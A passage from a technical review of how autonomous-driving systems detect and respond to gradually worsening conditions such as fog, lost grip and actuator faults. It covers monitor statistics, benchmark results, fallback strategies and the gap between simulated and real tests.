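| Distance from centre | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 frames |
| Distance from centre | 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 frames |

Extending the distance monitor's memory from 10 frames to 20 cut its detection delay from 0.89 seconds to 0.66 without more false alarms. This is the most direct support from a driving simulator for accumulating evidence over time, although the experiment included no single-frame monitor for comparison. Extra reconstructions of the same image hardly helped, perhaps because they all share whatever was odd about it. Making 20 of them also took 75 milliseconds, which is too slow for a system that receives a new image every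 50 milliseconds.

The false-alarm figures are limited evidence that false alarms are rare. A typical run lasted about seven seconds, so the 108 control runs total roughly 13 minutes of driving. With no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per hour at 95% confidence. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using a separate set of runs for that search.

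The ramps lasted only three to five seconds, so the experiment can't show what would happen over ten minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos kept the monitor's memory short because consecutive frames are so similar that a martingale run over the whole drive would keep growing even in normal conditions. A 20-frame window limits that problem but discards all evidence more than a second old. On a ten-minute ramp, such a monitor would behave much like one that scores each moment separately.

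The results don't show whether a delay of about a second left the car enough room to stop, because CARLA's rain doesn't reduce grip and the researchers ended each run when the alarm went off. In a second experiment, with misleading lines painted on the road, the monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

### Gradual and abrupt faults compared

Neither study compares a slow fault with a sudden one of the same kind. Mittag and colleagues make that comparison in OOD-RL-Bench, but they use LunarLander rather than a driving task. LunarLander is a simple simulation in which a controller fires engines to land a small craft. The controller receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, instead of camera images.

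The benchmark contains nine types of fault. For five of them, the researchers edit recorded runs by adding noise, deleting readings, shuffling readings over time, delaying them or shifting them all to a new range. The other four affect the craft during flight. A stuck engine control repeats an old command, and an abrupt change in dynamics multiplies all the craft's movements by a constant factor. A third fault applies that factor only when the main engine fires. The fourth is gradual, with the factor rising from 1 over 200 steps and then staying constant.

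Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs per fault. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began at step 166. The table gives averages across all nine faults. Each AUROC is based on comparing faulty runs with fault-free runs at the same time steps. A run with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time left after the fault begins.

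| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a recent window, such as average and slope | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How rare the current state is | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread between several predictions | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130.3 |
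| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How quickly similar paths separate | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The gradual fault was harder to detect than the abrupt one. The dynamics model had the highest AUROC on both, at 0.927 for the abrupt fault and 0.869 for the gradual one. With its threshold set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it would also flag 17% of normal steps in the abrupt case and 49% in the gradual case. The time-series features detected both faults fastest, but their average delay rose from 27 steps for the abrupt fault to 81 for the gradual one. By then, the gradual fault had completed about 40% of its ramp.

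Despite its good ranking, the dynamics model almost never raised an alarm in time. Its average delay was 297 steps for the abrupt change and 326 for the gradual one, close to the maximum of 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest error in held-out normal data, and scores on faulty data rarely exceeded it. A test that added up the same errors over time might have used these smaller but persistent increases.

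The researchers had expected the benchmark's CUSUM detector to do well on gradual drift, but it was neither the best-ranked nor the fastest. Across all nine faults, its AUROC was no better than chance. One likely reason is that CUSUM assumes that the average error stays constant in normal conditions, while a landing has distinct phases. When they labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, CUSUM still gave an AUROC of 0.637, which suggests that its running total tended to grow even without a fault.

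The same problem could arise when a car goes from an open motorway into a tunnel. The monitor would need to compare the errors with what is normal for that kind of road before adding them up. The LunarLander test shows that the derivation above holds only if the score is stable in good conditions. It doesn't show that CUSUM fails on slow change in general, because it covers only one trained controller, one environment and one error signal.

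Early evidence in the benchmark can also be weak. For the abrupt fault, the dynamics model's AUROC fell from 0.927 at a severity of 0.8 to 0.608 at 0.1, where the craft's movements were only 15% larger than normal. A slow ramp keeps the craft at low severity for longer, so a monitor can collect more of this weak evidence, but little of it stands out at any one moment.

### When the reference drifts too

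Engineers may want to keep updating a monitor's baseline of normal images with recent data, because roads, seasons and ageing cameras change the images in harmless ways. But these updates can also make a dangerous change part of the baseline.

A common method moves the reference a small fraction $a$ of the way towards each new error:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + a(e_t - v_{t-1})$$

If the error rises by $r$ per frame, the reference soon rises at the same rate and lags behind by about $r/a$. The monitor measures only this lag. With $a = 0.01$ and a slack of 0.5, a rise of 0.01 per frame produces a lag of 1, which exceeds the slack and eventually triggers CUSUM. A rise of 0.001 per frame produces a lag of only 0.1, so without noise the total stays at zero and CUSUM never raises an alarm, even if the error climbs to ten times the level at which the controller fails.

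The fog ramp rises by 0.0005 per frame, so the lag exceeds 0.5 only if $a$ is below 0.001, which means the reference must have a memory of more than 1,000 frames, or 50 seconds. With any fixed memory, the monitor will miss a ramp that is slow enough.

Luo and colleagues' method offers a way to avoid this. Their network keeps learning from new images, but the monitor always compares the latest image with one from the original stored set. But harmless changes will eventually trigger the monitor too, so someone has to decide when new conditions are safe enough to add to the stored set.

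### Changes that leave no trace

Adding up evidence over time can't reveal a change that doesn't affect the data. Ice, for example, can have almost no effect on the data while a car cruises without braking.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if the present driving policy $\pi_0$ produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories with and without it:

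$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{normal},T} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{changed},T}$$

The equation has to hold for every time $T$ between the change and when the agent receives a new task. It does if the policy never enters a situation in which the two systems respond differently. Every statistic calculated from the data then has the same distribution in both systems, so no passive monitor can tell them apart. For CUSUM, $r$ is therefore zero.

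Nguyen and Huynh study faults that weaken an actuator by a constant factor. A brake that has lost half its force is dormant only while nobody uses it, because even light braking would reveal the loss. Lost grip is harder to detect because ice limits the maximum force. On a road that allows 1 m/s² of braking, a car can still respond almost normally to a command for 0.5 m/s². Lost grip is rarely dormant in the strict sense, since tyres slip a little more on ice and a thermometer may give a warning, but the evidence during gentle driving may be too weak to use.

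The proposed solution is to have the agent test its own actuators. It has a set of short test movements, each designed to exercise one actuator, and picks the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty relative to its drawbacks. It then compares the response with two predictions, one for a healthy system and one for a known fault. For example, a short braking pulse should slow a healthy car by 1 m/s and a car with 35% of its braking force by 0.35 m/s. If the car slows by 0.5 m/s, the shortfall is 0.5 m/s, compared with the 0.65 m/s predicted for the fault, which implies that half the braking force remains.

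The agent first uses the result to update its belief about which actuator has failed. It updates its estimate of the remaining force only if the response fits a fault better than normal operation, so that random variation doesn't create a false estimate. It then strengthens its commands to compensate. If the predicted performance on the next task is still too low, it switches to a fallback.

Across six simulated robots, the share of faults the method detected ranged from 17% on a humanoid to nearly all on a swimmer. Random tests also found 99% of the swimmer's faults, but only 9% of those on a four-legged robot, where the method found 56%. In experiments with a limit on testing, the method found 20% of faults with two tests and 48% with four. Nguyen and Huynh measured detection only in runs with a fault, so these figures don't show how often the method raises a false alarm.

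Their experiments also include steering and braking faults in CarRacing, a simple driving game. They report the performance lost compared with the best possible policy, averaged over this game and a two-legged walking task. With 30% of the actuator's force remaining, their method's loss was 0.089, compared with 0.096 to 0.097 for the other methods, a gap no larger than the reported uncertainty. With 70% remaining, it did no better than two of the others. Mild faults produce responses that are hard to separate from noise, so active testing may also miss the early part of a slow decline. The faults in these experiments stayed constant once they began, and none involved a gradual loss of grip.

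Simulator testers can use the same idea to score a grip ramp fairly. Every few seconds, they can save the simulation and brake firmly in a copy of it, which shows how much grip is left without disturbing the main run. They can also compare the main run's data with data from a matching drive on a dry road. If the copy shows a dangerous loss of grip but the data from the two drives look the same, even a better passive monitor would have had nothing to detect. The car would need to test the grip itself by braking, and on a real road, braking firmly on ice could start the skid that the test was meant to prevent.

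## What does the vehicle do after the alarm, and does it work?

After an alarm, a car can slow down, plan more cautiously, hand control to a simpler program, ask a person for help, or stop. Each response depends on something that worsening conditions may already have made unavailable.

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Estimates of visibility and grip | The car overestimates the grip and stays too fast |
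| Plan for the worst case | Several models that disagree about risky plans | All the models miss the same hazard |
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | Accurate readings of speed, position and obstacles | Conditions break the assumptions behind the verification |
| Keep a stopping path available | A stretch of road known to be clear | The car's picture of the road is wrong or out of date |
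| Ask a person | Time for the person to respond | The car reaches the hazard first |
| Stop | Room to brake, and following traffic that can react | Another vehicle hits the stopped car |

A car can combine these, for instance by slowing down while it waits for a person to take over.

### How slow is slow enough?

To stop from speed $v$, a car needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

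where $t_r$ is the reaction time, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (roughly 0.7 on a good road surface and 0.3 on packed snow) and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, braking takes about 29 metres at a friction of 0.7 and 68 metres at 0.3. A one-second reaction adds 20 metres, for totals of 49 and 88.

Suppose fog limits visibility to 60 metres and a stopped lorry comes into view. With a friction of 0.7, the car stops in time. With 0.3, it hits the lorry at about 46 km/h even if it brakes as hard as the road allows. To be able to stop within the visible distance $V$, the car can drive no faster than

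$$v_{\text{safe}} = \mu g\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2V}{\mu g}} - t_r\right).$$

With 60 metres of visibility and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the safe speed is about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. If the car takes two seconds to recognise the lorry and start braking, the safe speed falls to 50 km/h. A car that wrongly assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7 would calculate a safe speed of 82 km/h and hit the lorry at about 62 km/h.

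When conditions worsen slowly, slowing down delays a car only slightly. On the ten-minute fog ramp where visibility falls by a constant percentage, a car doing 72 km/h on packed snow doesn't need to slow until about eight minutes in, when visibility reaches 88 metres. It can then slow gradually to 51 km/h over the last two minutes, and it ends only about 350 metres behind a car that kept its speed.

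### When should a simpler controller take over?

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a simple controller that engineers can fully verify with a more capable one that they can't. The capable controller drives as long as the simple one could still take over safely. The switching rule therefore depends on the car's physical situation, not on how unfamiliar the camera images look.

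If the simple controller only brakes in its lane, the capable one may keep driving while

$$v(\Delta + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \le D.$$

Here $D$ is the distance the car estimates to be clear and $\Delta$ is the time until the next check. At 20 m/s, with a friction of 0.3 and a check every tenth of a second, the car switches when $D$ drops below 90 metres. If engineers wrote the rule for a friction of 0.7, the car would switch at 51 metres, which is far too late on snow.

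$D$ is the weak point in fog because it comes from the camera. If the vision system fails to detect the lorry, the rule leaves the learned controller in charge, so a Simplex design still needs a monitor for its perception.

Another approach is to keep a stopping path available throughout the drive. The planner repeatedly looks for two plans that begin with the same command, one that continues the trip and one that ends in a safe stop. The car executes only the shared first command and then plans again. If the planner can't find such a pair, the car follows the last stopping plan. Before a bridge with no shoulder, for example, the planner would have to confirm that the car could stop safely in its lane.

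Sinha and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, fallback-safe model predictive control. *AutoAgent0* describes it as combining a calibrated perception monitor with planning that keeps the fallback feasible. Gradually thickening fog makes such a fallback harder to guarantee, because there is no clear last moment when the camera was still reliable. A stopping plan made two seconds ago may rely on images nearly as poor as the current ones.

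### Returning to normal driving without flickering

When conditions worsen slowly, a monitor's score may stay near its threshold for a while and cross it many times. If each frame's score were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, a car that changed mode at every crossing would switch about ten times a second at 20 frames per second. Scores from consecutive real frames are less independent, so the car would probably switch less often, but it could still brake and accelerate repeatedly.

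Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for returning to normal driving than for leaving it. With $s_t$ as the current score and $\bar s_t$ as its average over the past five seconds, a simple rule is:

$$\text{start the fallback if } s_t \ge h_{\text{on}}, \qquad \text{resume if } \bar s_t \le h_{\text{off}}, \qquad h_{\text{off}} < h_{\text{on}}.$$

The car reacts to a single high score but needs five seconds of good evidence before it resumes. Requiring a warning to persist before raising an alarm also reduces flicker, but it can be dangerous. One monitor in the *AutoAgent0* experiments had to give three warnings in a row before it could intervene. In one run, it gave fewer than three consecutive warnings about a pedestrian, and the car hit the pedestrian.

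Hysteresis doesn't help if the fallback lowers the score. A monitor that compares predicted and actual motion will measure almost no error once a car has stopped on ice. If the car resumes because the score is back to normal, it will slide again at the next bend. To resume safely, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own speed, such as a measurement of visibility or a gentle braking test.

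### Robust imitative planning

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning (RIP), a planner that becomes more cautious without handing over control, and CARNOVEL, a benchmark for testing it in CARLA. The planner learned from recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a single town. It then attempted each of 27 unfamiliar scenes ten times. The scenes included unusual turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town.

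RIP uses an ensemble of networks. Each network $q_k$ estimates how likely the autopilot would be to follow a path $y$ in a scene $x$. The worst-case version of RIP gives each path the lowest score that any network assigns it, and then picks the path with the highest result:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \left[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)\right]$$

The last term favours paths that end near the goal $G$. Another version replaces the lowest score with the average.

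For example, suppose three networks give path A scores of −1, −1 and −6, and path B scores of −3, −3 and −4. Both paths end equally close to the goal. The averaging version picks A because its average score is −2.7, compared with −3.3 for B. The worst-case version picks B because its lowest score is −4, compared with −6 for A.

The networks' disagreement about a path also serves as a warning signal:

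$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y \mid x)\right]$$

In the example, the disagreement is 5.6 for path A and 0.2 for path B.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
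| Learning by cheating | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |
| Single imitative model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| RIP, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| RIP, lowest score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The ensemble that used its most optimistic network's score did little better than a single model overall, and worse on turns and roundabouts. RIP's gain therefore came from how it combined the scores, not just from having several networks. Using the most pessimistic score wasn't always best either, since averaging the scores worked better on hills. In the busy town, a version of learning by cheating that read the true positions of other road users from the simulator succeeded in 65.5% of trials, slightly more than either version of RIP.

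To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. RIP's disagreement score was a useful warning of a crash, but the single model's likelihood score was not. At 20 m/s, a car travels 80 metres in four seconds, which is enough to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.7 but not at 0.3.

A faster version chose from 64 preset paths instead of calculating a new one. It ran about 20 times as fast and worked just as well in familiar scenes, but performed noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. Other fallbacks that rely on a fixed list of manoeuvres may have the same weakness.

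An adaptive version, AdaRIP, gets a path from an expert when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The car follows this path, and the planner adds it to its training data and updates its networks. On the hardest scenes, the planner succeeded more often as it received more demonstrations. However, updating the networks can erase what they learned earlier, and the networks may need many demonstrations. The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which could respond immediately, so the results don't show whether a person could have helped in time.

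CARNOVEL's success rate doesn't measure whether a car stops when it should, because a trial succeeds only if the car reaches its destination. A car that stopped safely before a roundabout it couldn't handle would count as a failure, just like one that crashed there. Only the benchmark's separate measure, infractions per kilometre, would penalise the crash.

### Do newer driving models know when to stop?

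In several of *Fail2Drive*'s scenarios, the right response is to stop and wait. *Fail2Drive* pairs 100 short standard routes with 100 altered versions, each with one specific change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was an average of 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the standard ones. For SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, it fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

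The size of the drop depended on the response each scene required. For the four strongest models, a score that combines success rate with penalties for infractions fell by only 7.2% when the model had to slow or stop for an unfamiliar-looking object, but by 53.6% when the scene required behaviour that was rare in standard CARLA data. In one such scene, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. In another, a group of pedestrians walks along the lane, and SimLingo collided in 87% of its attempts.

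Better perception alone wouldn't fix these failures. The model PlanT 2.0 received the exact positions of objects from the simulator, yet its score on the blocked-road scenes fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed. In unfamiliar situations, the models usually kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. Most of the scenes were survivable, since a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's information succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes.

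The models also sometimes reacted when they didn't need to. PlanT 2.0 swerved around construction sites and mailboxes that were near its path but not blocking it. Both PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on routes where they should have driven normally.

Developers can train some of the missing behaviour into a model. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive in CARLA with an expert program ready to take over. The expert simulated the next few moments and took control if braking on the current path wouldn't prevent a collision but another path was still safe. This places the takeover near an estimated point of no return, much like the latest safe switch in a degradation test. SimLingo then trained on the expert's actions.

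On *Fail2Drive*'s changed routes, SimLingo's success rate rose from 55% to 66%. SimLingo also learned to slow down and stop at fully blocked roads, although that scenario wasn't in the new training data. On the standard routes, its success rate barely changed, from 79.3% to 80.0%.

The timing of the takeover mattered. On Bench2Drive, another set of CARLA routes, the full method succeeded on 73.5% of attempts, compared with 69.9% without takeovers near the point of no return. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model only on what happened after each takeover, the success rate was 68.0%. They could only approximate the point of no return, because they assumed that other vehicles wouldn't react and considered a limited set of escape paths.

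After this training, SimLingo still failed on a third of the changed routes. CARNOVEL and *Fail2Drive* test whether a model responds well to an unfamiliar scene. Neither gradually worsens conditions during a drive, so they don't test whether the model would notice such a change.

### Is braking enough?

A car that stops to avoid a collision may then be unable to continue. To address this, *AutoAgent0* adds a rule-based check and a set of recovery manoeuvres to an existing driving model. The check rejects planned paths that would cause a collision, leave the road or break other rules. If it rejects every path, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as braking, creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing, which must also pass the check. If the manoeuvre fails, the vision-language model receives the reason and can try again, up to three calls in all. If no acceptable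 manoeuvre is found, the car brakes.

The researchers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned driving model. The table gives averages over *Fail2Drive*'s standard and changed routes.

| System | Success rate | Collisions per route | Fallbacks per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | None |
| With rule check and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 | Not available |
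| With improved scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |
| Full system with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 | 26.2 |

Adding the rule check and braking prevented more than three-quarters of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. Better information about the scene then raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, a larger gain than came from adding recovery manoeuvres later. Part of the full system's gain therefore came from recognising hazards and avoiding false alarms. For these tests, the researchers had trained extra detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles.

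When braking was the only fallback, the system triggered it about once every 18 metres. The recovery manoeuvres reduced this to once every 49 metres, because the car could often get past the problem instead of braking for it again.

Per 100 routes, the recovery manoeuvres added about nine successes but also about nine collisions. Whether they are worth using depends on what happens to a car that remains stopped. In the simulator, it runs out of time after 180 seconds. On a motorway, the driver behind might crash into it, but on a quiet street the delay might be harmless.

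A wider choice of manoeuvres helped only when the system chose well. Compared with braking alone, picking manoeuvres at random gave a slightly lower success rate (73.0%) and four times as many collisions. Letting the language model choose raised the success rate to 77.0%. Telling the model why the check had rejected a manoeuvre raised it to 83.4%, whereas the same number of attempts without that feedback gave 77.3%.

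On 80 pairs of routes, the researchers also compared their system with six other ways of supervising SparseDriveV2, including a safe-distance rule, two predictive controllers and an uncertainty monitor. *AutoAgent0* raised the success rate from 63.8% to 83.8%, while the other six all lowered it, to between 46.3% and 61.3%. The researchers built or adapted those six themselves and drove each route only once, so other teams might get better results from them.

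The individual runs show how a correct warning can fail to help. In one, the safe-distance rule called for braking as animals crossed the road, but the system kept the original plan because that plan had a higher overall score, and the car crashed. In another, a predictive controller braked in time but then stayed stopped until the simulation ended. Testers should therefore log both when the alarm sounds and which command the car executes.

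The recovery system's default language model, Anthropic's Opus 5, typically took 4.7 seconds to answer. A car doing 20 m/s travels about 94 metres in that time, so it would need to brake while waiting. The language model can help a stopped car decide how to continue, but it is too slow to replace an emergency brake. On NavSafe-∞, another driving benchmark, adding the recovery system to SparseDriveV2 raised success from 48.8% to 63.6% but lowered the comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

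### Which manoeuvres can a damaged car still perform?

A fault in the steering or wheels can make it unsafe to use a fallback such as pulling around an obstacle. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, built a system to predict this before the car commits to a manoeuvre. They simulated a research vehicle whose four wheels can each steer, drive and brake independently. Their 33,300 runs combined 222 sections of real road with 15 manoeuvres and 10 levels of actuator performance, including normal performance.

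A neural network predicts a range for how far the car will stray sideways from its planned path. The researchers then correct this range using runs that the network hasn't trained on. For each such run $i$, they calculate how far the true deviation $y_i$ fell outside the predicted range:

$$E_i = \max\left(\hat y_{\text{low},i} - y_i,\; y_i - \hat y_{\text{high},i}\right)$$

For example, if about 90% of these errors are no larger than 3 centimetres, the researchers extend each future range by 3 centimetres at both ends. New runs from the same conditions should then fall within their ranges at least 90% of the time.

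An average of 90% can hide poor predictions in harder conditions. With one correction for all roads, the predicted ranges contained the true deviation in 94.3% of tests on straighter roads but only 84.8% on more curved ones. With separate corrections for each kind of road, the figures were 90.5% and 90.8%.

In one example, the car approaches an obstacle at 50 km/h and can change lanes gently or sharply. The system rejects any manoeuvre that might take the car 67.5 centimetres or more from its path. When all actuators work normally, the highest predicted deviation is 32 centimetres, so the system accepts every option. With severe steering faults, the predicted deviation ranges from 45 centimetres for the gentlest lane change to 87 for the sharpest, which the system rejects. If it rejects every option, the car stops in its lane.

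If steering worsened gradually, such a system could rule out sharp manoeuvres first and gentler ones later. Reuter and colleagues didn't test this, because each fault stayed constant during a run. The system needs a separate component to measure the faults. Its 90% guarantee covers only conditions like those in the simulations, and even then up to one prediction in ten can be wrong. The system predicts sideways error, not stopping distance, so it can't confirm that the in-lane stop is safe when the brakes are failing.

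### Asking for help

If a person needs ten seconds to take over, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 200 metres in that time, more than three times as far as it can see in fog with 60 metres of visibility. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an AI agent should ask for help when it recognises an unfamiliar or uncertain situation, and act cautiously until help arrives. A car following this approach would slow down as soon as it asks the person to take over.

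Plaut's research agenda covers five projects, none of which involves driving. One uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. They let the agent hand control to an expert, which kept control for the rest of the level. This rule prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth, but a car that used it couldn't resume driving itself after a brief patch of fog.

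Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations, including ensemble disagreement, did no better than asking for help at random. The two best strategies were asking when the agent gave a low probability to its preferred action and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second worked because a CoinRun agent that had been playing for a long time had probably missed the coin. It depends on mistakes being harmless until the agent asks for help, which is true of running to a wall in the game but not of driving into fog.

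Another project gave 12 language models the option to quit risky tasks that involved software tools. With specific instructions on when to quit, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment doesn't show whether the option to quit caused the improvement or whether any safety reminder would have had the same effect. Quitting a computer task is also usually less dangerous than stopping a car in traffic.

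Plaut also describes a mathematical result for agents that can't ask for help. At each step, the agent either follows its learned policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of zero, but the agent doesn't find out what it would have earned by acting. The proof assumes that the reward $r$ for acting can't change suddenly as situations become less familiar:

$$|r(x) - r(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

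For example, if the reward is 1 in a fully familiar situation and $L$ is 0.5, acting can't produce a loss until the situation is more than 2 units away. The agent can therefore explore gradually outwards from what it knows. Over time, its average reward approaches that of the best possible policy.

This assumption seems to suit slowly thickening fog, where each step is only slightly less familiar than the last. But the danger can still jump if a lorry has stopped just beyond the visible distance. The proof also treats situations as independent, whereas each moment of a drive depends on the one before. And a car that abstains by stopping may put itself in danger.

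### The cost of a needless fallback

Stopping has drawbacks, so a car that can only carry on or stop has to wait until the risk is fairly high. If it can also slow down, it can act on much weaker evidence.

Suppose a crash costs 10,000 units, slowing down costs 1 and stopping costs 100. Slowing prevents 60% of crashes and stopping prevents 95%. If $p$ is the probability of a crash when the car carries on as normal, the expected costs are:

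| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Carry on | $10{,}000p$ |
| Slow down | $4{,}000p + 1$ |
| Stop | $500p + 100$ |

Slowing becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 1 in 6,000, and stopping becomes better than slowing at about 1 in 35. If the car could only stop or continue at full speed, it should stop once the risk reaches about 1 in 95. These thresholds come from invented numbers, but their order holds whenever slowing is much less disruptive than stopping and still prevents a good share of the crashes. An alarm at the first sign of fog may therefore be useful if it makes the car slow down, even though stopping would be needlessly disruptive.

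The harm from stopping also depends on where the car is. If it rises to 1,000 on a foggy motorway because a following vehicle may hit the car, stopping becomes better than slowing only when the risk exceeds about 29%. A robotaxi that stops in traffic can also block other road users. Testers can't estimate these harms if the simulation contains no following traffic or ends as soon as the car stops. The simulation needs to run long enough to show whether another vehicle hits the car, and whether the car can eventually move off or reach a safer place.

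## Do results from simulators hold for real vehicles?

In a simulator, the example car may stop safely in fog only because its tyres grip better, or its camera shows the lorry more clearly, than they would on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen on a road, which wastes engineers' time but is less likely to hurt anyone.

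A gradual-degradation test gives engineers four results they might want to apply to a real car: the controller's competence limit, the monitor's threshold, the ranking of monitors and the fallback's success rate. Any one of these can be wrong for the real car even if the others are right.

The competence limit changes if simulated fog hides more or less than real fog. Suppose the controller begins to fail at a visibility of 103 metres in the simulator but at 140 metres on the road. A monitor that raises an alarm at 120 metres would warn before the controller begins to fail in the simulator, but after it begins to fail on the road.

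A threshold set in simulation can fail on a real vehicle because, even in good weather, real images contain sensor noise, dirt and fine texture that a renderer may leave out. Suppose a monitor's score averages 1.0 in clear simulated weather and 2.0 in simulated fog, so engineers set the threshold at 1.5. If the real scores are 1.8 and 2.4, the alarm will sound in both conditions, because the monitor reacts to the change from rendered to real images. The score is still higher in fog than in clear weather, so a new threshold of 2.1 might fix the problem.

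A ranking of monitors can reverse between simulators if one monitor relies on a cue that exists in only one of them. At the 5% threshold, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught more misbehaviours than the simple autoencoder in the Udacity simulator, but fewer unsafe plans in AlpaSim.

How well the fallback works depends on brakes, tyres and following traffic, which may not affect a camera-based monitor. A well-timed alarm is little help if the car stops in 75 metres in the simulator but needs 100 metres on a real road.

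### A model car and its simulated twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a small physical car with a simulated copy. The car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric model called a Donkey Car, drove around an 11-metre indoor track at up to 5 km/h. The researchers trained each of the three network designs from the SelfOracle experiment twice, once on simulated laps and once on real ones, and checked that all six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

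In good conditions, the steering angles in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the real car followed a less smooth path. Comparing only the steering angles would not have revealed this difference.

The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive, using 19 effects at five strengths. Each network drove one lap in each world for every combination of effect and strength, for a total of 570 laps across the networks. The table shows the combined results for the three designs.

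| Effect on the images | Laps in each world | Error-free laps in simulation | Error-free laps on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Contrast, brightness or colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close, but the simulator gave far better results than the real-world tests when contrast, brightness or colour changed. This difference matters for any test in which daylight fades. The weather results look similar in both settings, but software drew the fog, frost, snow and rain over the camera images each time, so the results don't show whether simulated fog resembles real fog.

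Stocco and colleagues also scored each lap from 0 (no error) to 15 (leaving the track for good in the first section). The scores matched in 58% of the 285 combinations. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

In a further analysis, which also included images deliberately altered to mislead the networks, 25 of the 86 tests that succeeded in simulation failed on the real car. The researchers tried to predict these failures from the networks' uncertainty during the simulated laps. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 tests on the real car would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and avoided 44 physical tests. The four missed failures are 16% of the real failures, though the researchers describe them as about 5%, which is their share of all 86 tests.

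Uncertainty was also higher on the real car, so a monitor's threshold set in a simulator may not suit a real vehicle. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. At 0.8 standard deviations, the conventional minimum for a large difference, a threshold that flags one simulated frame in 1,000 would flag about one real frame in 90, assuming the scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both settings. However, the real and simulated cars used separately trained networks, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

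Each effect kept the same strength for a whole lap, so the experiment compares how well the controllers handle altered images. It includes no gradual increase in strength, alarm or fallback.

### Replacing one simulated part at a time

To find out which parts of a simulator cause the mismatch, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four ways of testing a small indoor car:

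- In full simulation, software provides both the images and the car's movements.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves around the track, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with some simulated objects added.
- In a real test, everything is physical.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a camera-based steering network trained on real images. The other used a depth sensor to find obstacles and a separate program to plan a path around them. The table gives the number of failures and total runs for the three cases where simulated and real results disagreed.

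| Test | Real car | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
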